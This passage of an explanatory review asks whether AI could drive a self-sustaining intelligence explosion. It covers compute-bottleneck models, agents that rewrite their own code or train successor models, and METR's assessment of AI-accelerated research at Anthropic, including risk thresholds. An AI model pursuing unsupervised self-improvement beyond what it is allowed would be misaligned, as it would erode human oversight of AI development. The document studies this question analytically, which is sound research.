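| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows differ little at ten times the labour, but enormously at a million times. A study of American manufacturing found a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital, close to the value in the fourth row. Researchers at Epoch argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency had increased tenfold.

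Yudkowsky guessed at the same trade-off in his reply to Chollet. He thought AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast, because they would still have to wait for experiments. He thought processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. His figure for faster brains is higher than any in the thousandfold column, so he evidently considered labour more important than computing power.

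Acceleration can end well before the speed reaches the ceiling. Suppose the effort in the research equation is the formula's Y, and labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency is then quicker than the last only while r × s is above 1, where s is the percentage rise in effort from a 1 percent rise in labour. With equal weights, s starts at 0.5. If ρ is −0.2, s falls to 0.2 by the time labour has grown a thousandfold.

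In this model, progress would therefore not accelerate with an r of 2. With an r of 4, it would accelerate until labour had grown about 240-fold, when research effort would be 7.6 times today's level. After that, each doubling would take longer than the one before, although effort could still rise towards 32 times today's level. These results assume that more efficient software doesn't allow the laboratory to run more experiments.

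### Evidence from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 instead of figures for factories. They first worked out when growth would reach infinity on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, and if σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. In that case, people could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

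To estimate σ, they examined how companies responded to prices. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more of it per employee if it can easily replace people with computers, but only a little more if it needs the two in nearly fixed proportions. In the data, computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power are strong substitutes.

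But experiments also got bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but statistical error could explain an estimate this close to zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

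The same history can support both conclusions, depending on whether the input is measured as computing power or as large experiments. Suppose that the price of computing power falls by 90% while wages stay the same, and that the largest models need a hundred times as much computing power. A large experiment then costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that a company spends a growing share of its budget on computing. If the input is computing power, the company is buying more of something that has become cheaper, which suggests that it can use computers in place of people. If the input is large experiments, the company is devoting more of its budget to something that has become more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without those experiments.

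Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. The largest gap is in the data on research compute. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

This is a particular problem for the second estimate, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The estimate also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Once training compute is held constant, the estimate depends only on whether companies employed fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of computing power. They hardly did, but that could have many causes during a race to build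 larger models.

Whitfill and Wu identify a problem with the first estimate. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The question is therefore whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. In their review, Chan and colleagues likewise consider it unclear whether experiments must grow in proportion, but they read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if so.

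### Whether the limit comes early or late

Davidson expects the limit to have little effect until an explosion is well under way. One reason he gives in Forethought's paper is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a given model, the laboratory can train twice as many of them on the same computers. Labour and experiments then grow together, and neither holds back the other. In the earlier condition, s rises to 1, so progress accelerates if r is above 1, whatever the value of ρ.

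This reply works only if experiments with models of a fixed size remain useful. If every experiment has to be nearly as large as the laboratory's biggest model, better software doesn't help, because the laboratory will use the same improvement to make its biggest model more capable. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster over the past ten years than the world's supply of AI computing power. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving.

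That is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is close to zero. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, since the number of researchers also grew and may have made up for the missing experiments. (Whitfill and Wu's data can't test Davidson's claim, because they assume that the number of such experiments stayed constant.)

Researchers can often learn from much smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They expect AI researchers to find more ways to save computing power, such as removing mistakes before an experiment starts or stopping it as soon as the result is clear. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale may be easier than predicting which new method will work best at that scale. Some work also needs little computing power,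 such as improving prompts and the software around a model. In Forethought's paper, Davidson counts this among his most important reasons, since only one such route to better AI has to work.

Davidson also doubts that figures from factories apply to research. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies have time to reorganise their work around the input they have most of. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise theirs in days or weeks.

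Factory data also show the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was a factor of six, though eight guesses are not much evidence.

Davidson also uses the formula in reverse, estimating ρ from the maximum speed-up he finds plausible. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the limit is thirtyfold or less. With equal weights, this puts ρ between about −0.2 and 0. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a lower limit, since nobody has observed research with a thousand times the labour and the same computers.

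Davidson says that values of ρ in this range make little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 32 times as fast for ρ = 0 and 10 times as fast for ρ = −0.2, which is already about a threefold difference. Both speeds would be extraordinary, but the slower one would leave people considerably more time to react. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress could overcome the compute bottleneck, which he defines as increasing effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without additional hardware. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra computers.

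Training takes time as well as computing power. Chan and colleagues write that a training run can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson suggest that laboratories could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten their training runs. If efficiency improved thirtyfold, a laboratory could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Each round would then be shorter than the last, but would improve the model less than if the laboratory had used the whole gain to make it more capable.

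AI systems that do research run on computers, so a laboratory with a fixed stock has to divide it between running them and running their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for each use as a separate possible bottleneck, along with human labour, data and computing power for training. Data may become scarce first. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced this text with problems whose answers a computer can check, but this may not work in fields where feedback comes from slow physical experiments.

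The estimates of r also have little bearing on the period before AI systems can do all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets the same computers do more of the automated work and leaves fewer tasks to people. If the second change is slower than the first, the tasks left to people eventually hold back the research, however many AI researchers the computers can run.

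## What AI systems have achieved when set to improve AI

The estimates of r come from research by people who used computers as tools. Since 2025, several groups have tested more directly how well machines design machines, by having AI systems try to improve AI and measuring the results.

Such work could lead to further improvements through three loops. In the software loop, an AI system improves the software around a fixed language model, such as its instructions, tools and memory. In the efficiency loop, it reduces the computing power needed to train or run models, which leaves more for research. In the successor loop, it produces a more capable model that takes over the research, as Good imagined. A loop closes when the improved system carries out the next round itself. Researchers have closed the software loop. In the efficiency loop, people still transfer the gains from one model to the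 next. The successor loop has closed only briefly, in an experiment with a small model.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and look at the results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built an agent that edits its own software. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests its changes instead of proving that they are useful. The first version could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds, each with four steps:

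1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the agent failed and suggests one improvement.
3. The agent makes this change to its own code.
4. The new version attempts up to 200 programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. The best agent solved 50 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for the first version. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents could not change the language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the archive or the rules for choosing a parent, so the gains came from using the same model better, for example by giving later versions the ability to edit single lines. Later versions also made several attempts at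 a task and chose the best, so part of the gain may come from using more computing power on each task.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether it matters which agent does the improving by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its progress tapered off early and ended at 39 percent. This comparison is the most relevant to Good's argument because it suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. But the comparison run cost only about $10,000, and the lower spending could explain some of the 11-point difference. It probably cost less partly because fewer of its agents could still edit code (33 percent against 51 percent), and broken agents are cheap to test.

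The design of the search also mattered. The system reached only 23 percent when it always modified its latest version instead of choosing one from the archive. People had designed the archive, so they deserve some of the credit for the self-improvement.

The improved software also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original software solved 19 percent of the tasks and the improved software solved 59.5 percent. The gains were smaller on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. During the run, the agents had used o3-mini to attempt the exercises. When either Claude model replaced it, the improved software scored little more than one percentage point above the original.

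Later systems changed parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can also rewrite the procedure for producing new versions, because skill at programming may not be the same as skill at self-improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) presents as another successor, chooses which agents to modify by estimating how well their descendants will do. The estimate is a practical substitute for the score that Wang's simulations had to compute in advance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let an agent learn from several tasks at once and from agents in other lines of descent. They showed by proof and simulation that this speeds up progress, assuming the effects of separate changes add up.

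Reported scores have risen since 2025. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7 and 78.3 percent for two newer systems on 60 SWE-bench tasks. These scores can't show that self-improvement has got better, because the newer systems used different language models than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and a better model raises the score on its own.

### Whether a better researcher is a better improver

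Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested agents on AI research instead of general programming. The tasks included training a model to perform well on a given measure, devising algorithms for contest problems and improving the software around another agent. An outer agent rewrote the research agent's code, and the new version replaced the current one if it scored higher on hidden data. Each version had the same budget per task, so a higher score couldn't come from a larger budget.

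The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites. Seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, each became the new best version, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Seven successive improvements sound like steady progress, but luck alone would produce several. Suppose that the scores of all 100 versions were random draws from the same range. The second version would beat the first with probability 1/2, the third would be the best so far with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of new records would be

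1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two more runs had two and four successful rewrites, so the average over all three was 4.3. The number of records therefore doesn't show that the rewrites built on one another.

Better evidence comes from four sets of tasks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites:

| Version | Programming contests (performance score) | Machine-learning contests (percentile, 0 to 1) | Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | Research code (improvement) |
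|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Engineers' agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The final version was clearly better than the original, and at least as good as the engineers' agent on all four. Most of the gain came in the first 47 steps. After that, only the contest score changed by more than the statistical error.

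In this run, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting, so the research agent never rewrote itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, which tested the version from step 47 as the rewriter against the engineers' agent. Each rewrote the same starting research agent in three runs of 50 steps. The final scores averaged 0.780 with the step-47 version doing the rewriting and 0.782 with the engineers' agent.

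The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, and the engineers' agent after about 40. If this difference is real, the improved agent found equally good improvements in half as many steps, which is the kind of speed-up that Good's argument requires. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because they ran each agent only three times, and more runs would have been too expensive. The test does show that an agent can be better at research tasks without being obviously better at improving research agents.

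### Faster training code and simpler chips

The efficiency loop has already produced improvements that developers use. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve code over repeated rounds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores each new program. The models then write variations, and the best correct ones become starting points for the next round.

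According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by an average of 23 percent. A kernel is a small program for one heavy calculation, in this case multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks. It also found redundant logic in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimized for Google's TPU chips.

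The faster kernel shortens training by much less than 23 percent. If the calculation took 5 percent of the training time, for example, training would be just under 1 percent shorter. That would leave about 1 percent more computing power for the next round of research, so AlphaEvolve would need many such improvements to speed up the loop noticeably. The kernel and the circuit are separate problems, so the results don't show whether a second improvement to either would be smaller than the first.

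Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains on a test that the company gives each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

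If progress was steady over these eleven months, the speed-up doubled about every 2.7 months. The same results look like diminishing returns when measured by the share of the original running time removed, because the older model removed 67 percent and the newer one only 31 percentage points more. If researchers want to run more experiments on the same computers, the speed-up is the better measure, because code that runs 52 times as fast allows 52 times as many experiments.

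However, Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training. The possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. AlphaEvolve's 23 percent is a more realistic guide to the gains possible on code experts have already worked on, although the result is older. The test doesn't show a closed loop either, because each new model starts from the same original code. Between tests, people at Anthropic improved Claude, with growing help from Claude itself.

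### Research with and without a score

AlphaEvolve and the training-code test both use a score that a computer can calculate repeatedly. Agents have also done well on less narrowly defined research when they had such a score. In April 2026, Anthropic set Claude agents to work on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the strong model only matched the weak one, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

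The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models as large as those the company releases. A high score on a small version of a problem can therefore overstate how useful the discovery is.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader test in which agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of models. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers' methods. The agents improved all ten scores without making the models less capable, and their methods still worked on models more than four times larger. These results show that agents can find better training methods, but the methods made the models safer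 rather than better at research, so they wouldn't directly speed up the next round of improvement.

Agents did much worse without a score to guide them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors judged the results and rejected both.

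Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have been hard on approaches unlike their own, but the contrast with Anthropic's projects is still informative. When a reliable score is available, an agent can try a hundred ideas and keep the best without knowing in advance which are promising. On an open question, it has to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach.

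Anthropic also has some evidence that this kind of judgement is improving. It collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases, and those of the best model of April 2026 in 64 percent. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

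### A model that trains its successor

Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. On a much smaller scale, a model has produced successors that continued the process. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let the open model Qwen3.8-27B change both the software around it and its own weights, and each new version took over the next round. A separate program controlled the tests and checked only whether a new version would run, not whether it was better. Each experiment had ten rounds of up to three hours, on a cluster with 32 graphics processors for training and 32 for running models.

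In one experiment, an AI system was set to improve how accurately it used knowledge. It initially answered 82 percent of 500 factual questions correctly, then rewrote its software and reached 85 percent. The new version wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88 percent. The two gains were equal, at about 15 questions each. The retrained model then took over but produced no further version that the controller accepted. An improved version therefore produced a better successor only once, which is too few times to show a trend.

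The successor got worse at some tasks. Its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 65 to 53 percent, and the share of command-line tasks it completed fell from 12 to 6 percent, though its score on competition mathematics rose from 53 to 67 percent. If a system gets better at the skill it is working on but worse at the skills it needs for research, the next round may go more slowly.

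Qu and colleagues also had two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the same small system. The table gives the scores, in percent, on one test related to each goal:

| Goal | Original system | Improved by itself | Improved by Sol | Improved by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 65.2 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Tool use | 12.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Knowledge | 82.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 82.0 |

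If the ability to improve AI rose in proportion to general ability, as Chalmers's thesis holds, the stronger models should have won easily. But they did much less work: Sol used little more than an hour and Astra four to five hours, while the small system used at least 25. Neither of the stronger models retrained the small one. The stronger models also did better on some other tests. The results therefore count against assuming that a more capable model will automatically make better improvements, but they don't show what Sol or Astra could achieve in the full 30 hours.

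### What a plateau can mean

Scores in such an experiment can stop rising because of diminishing returns, but also because the test leaves no room for improvement. Anthropic notes that models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to nearly the maximum in two years, and that errors in a test's questions often keep the highest achievable score below 100 percent. The agents in Srikanth and colleagues' experiment may also have achieved most of what the weather task allowed, since every run of the versions from steps 47 and 85 arrived at the same kind of solution, with almost identical scores.

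The fixed language model can also limit how far the system improves. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 50 percent with one model and 59.5 percent with a newer one, with no further change to its software. A plateau in the software loop may therefore end once a better model is available. Running the same software with several models would test this. In Srikanth and colleagues' experiment, more expensive models did no better than the one used, at least with small budgets per task, so the model may not have been the main limit there.

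A third possibility is that the search was too short. If the scores of new versions are random draws from the same range, then after 100 versions it takes another 100 to have an even chance of a new record. The number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, much as search depth in chess grows with the logarithm of computing power. Records become rarer even if the proposals are as good as ever, because each record is harder to beat than the last. An agent that makes better proposals as it improves could escape this pattern, which is why the comparison between fixed and improving agents matters.

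Returns would be truly diminishing if improvements kept getting harder to find even after researchers had provided a harder test, a better model and a longer search. The results from Srikanth and colleagues' programming contests are slight evidence of this, because scores rose to the end but more slowly. The average gain per proposed rewrite was about 3.8 points up to step 47 and about 2.0 from there to step 85, although both figures have wide margins of error. The engineers' agent made all the proposals, so the designer's ability stayed the same throughout. A designer that improved along the way might have kept up the earlier pace.

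## Which observations would tell diminishing from accelerating returns

Experiments that last a few days or weeks can't show how returns change over years. The companies that build the leading models have a longer record, and on several measures their models have improved faster since 2024 than before. This could be the start of the feedback that Good described. But the same companies have also raised more money, hired more people and bought more chips every year, which could speed up progress without help from AI.

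### One curve with two explanations

In the research equation, software efficiency A grows at a rate of R^l × A^(−b), where R is research effort. If g_A and g_R are the growth rates of efficiency and effort, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

growth rate of g_A = l × g_R − b × g_A

Progress speeds up as long as r × g_R is greater than g_A, whether a company hired the extra researchers or its AI systems supplied them. This can happen even if r is well below 1, provided that effort grows fast enough.

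Suppose that one laboratory has an r of 1.2 (l = 0.6 and b = 0.5). AI systems do all its research on a fixed set of computers, so its research effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles. A second laboratory has an r of 0.8 (l = 0.4 and b = 0.5) and gets no help from AI. It buys people and computers so quickly that its effort grows 2.8-fold with each doubling of efficiency. In both laboratories, the growth rate is then proportional to A^0.1, and if they start at the same speed, their progress is identical:

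| Doublings of efficiency | Months since the start | Effort in the first laboratory | Effort in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 33.6 | 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 43.4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 32 | 181 |

The second laboratory's effort grows at a plausible rate, 2.8-fold in the first year and nearly fourfold a year by the fifth doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with economists at several universities, cites estimates that each year the leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

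### What each explanation predicts

The difference appears if both laboratories stop adding people and computers after the fifth doubling. The next three doublings then take 8.5, 7.9 and 7.4 months in the first laboratory and 10.5, 14.8 and 21 months in the second. Cunningham and colleagues call the first pattern a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other input from outside the loop. No company has stopped adding people and computers for long enough to run this test.

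Progress per unit of research effort is a poor substitute because it falls in both laboratories, by 46 percent with each doubling of efficiency in the first and by 62 percent in the second. A better measure is progress per unit of input, counting only the people and computers that the laboratory pays for. This rises by 7 percent with each doubling in the first laboratory and still falls by 62 percent in the second. To use this measure, an observer would need to know how much of a company's research effort came from its budget and how much from better AI.

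Real feedback can also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI systems can improve only the second. Cutting the computing power for that step by a factor of ten makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. A second tenfold cut adds only another 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the AI system to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. One or two unusually short doublings could therefore mean only that AI systems have started making the improvements within their reach.

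### Task lengths and their ceiling

METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

That is a clear acceleration, but it coincided with a change in how companies train models. Around the end of 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that over the same few months, developers also spent more computing power on running models and made heavier use of reinforcement learning. Three of its four measures of capability accelerated around then. A single straight line best fits the fourth, which gives models five attempts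 to write working code without outside tools. Without any feedback from AI, a company can progress faster by moving more of its budget to a better training method, until it has no more to move.

METR's series also becomes uninformative at its upper end. Anthropic gives METR's estimates as about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested the next month. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, it fails too rarely to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. A lower bound of 16 hours is compatible with either a slowdown or a dramatic acceleration.

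### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, which has no such ceiling as long as researchers keep adding harder tests. According to figures Epoch published in September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without clearly speeding up or slowing down.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to this index, so a straight line on it corresponds to exponential growth in compute. To gain 14 points a year from compute alone, a developer would need 8.6 times as much each year. By the estimates they cite, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient. Together these would add 16 to 18 points a year, so ordinary growth in inputs is enough to explain the line. AI systems may still have helped by offsetting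 the growing difficulty of research, but there is no sign in the released models that they helped enough to bend the line upwards.

On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models gained 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, reaching its score about five months early, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above the trend. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch's index. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and other work for agents, which he considers more relevant to a feedback loop. He also discusses a jump in training compute as a rival explanation, and one model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

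### How much of the research AI does

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

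This is fast growth in automation, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If the 26 percent took no time and nothing else changed, the research would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude also helped with the remaining work, or smaller if the automated tasks were never what held up progress. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

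OpenAI's figures illustrate the inference problem. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company links the rise to wider use of its coding agent, Codex, but also says that its available computing power had grown significantly since 2025. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars a day in late August. That spending is an input, so by itself it can't show whether returns are diminishing or accelerating.

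Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers rely mostly on asking them. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are so large. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them. Counting output also has difficulties. Anthropic says its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

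### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

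The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

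METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which rules out one explanation other than AI feedback. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI explains 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that rate by about 1.7.

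This is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but not that the loop sustains itself. Training compute kept growing even if its growth didn't accelerate, so METR was not observing research with fixed inputs. A tool that made every researcher 1.7 times as productive, then never improved again, would also produce the same doubling. The evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be stronger if the rate of progress kept rising as each new model was used in the research.

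There are signs of this in the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the newer internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with the usual pace before and after it, because they raise the estimated acceleration from 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. He concedes that the public models alone could be read that way. But both figures are averages over about a year, so they can't show a steady increase in speed during that year.

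Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

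Outsiders can't check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

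The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts had differed before. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true value plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

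### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop must be to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the return to research (r), the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index, and the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They set r at 1 because, by their estimates, efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They set the third quantity at 6.5, so each point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for the loop to sustain itself.

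To find how much each point has added to engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. Since 1.09^16 is about 4, each point added about 9 percent. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they think it may be soon because each point now adds more than before.

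This verdict is sensitive to the estimates used. In one estimate the paper lists, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three times. That would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would exceed it. But a fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, as the paper acknowledges. If the gain were 1.4 to 2 times, as in METR's survey of technical workers, each point would add only 2 to 4 percent. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

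In staff polls included in METR's November assessment, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Even at face value, they don't clearly pass the threshold, because the models also improved quickly. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's index gains about 26 points a year. If productivity doubled in four months, for example, each point added about 8 percent to productivity, assuming that points on the two indices are comparable.

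Naam is more sceptical. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the lower productivity figures from METR's survey, the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues gives a shortfall of 3.5 to 7 times, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. Naam expects very rapid progress without a sudden explosion, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

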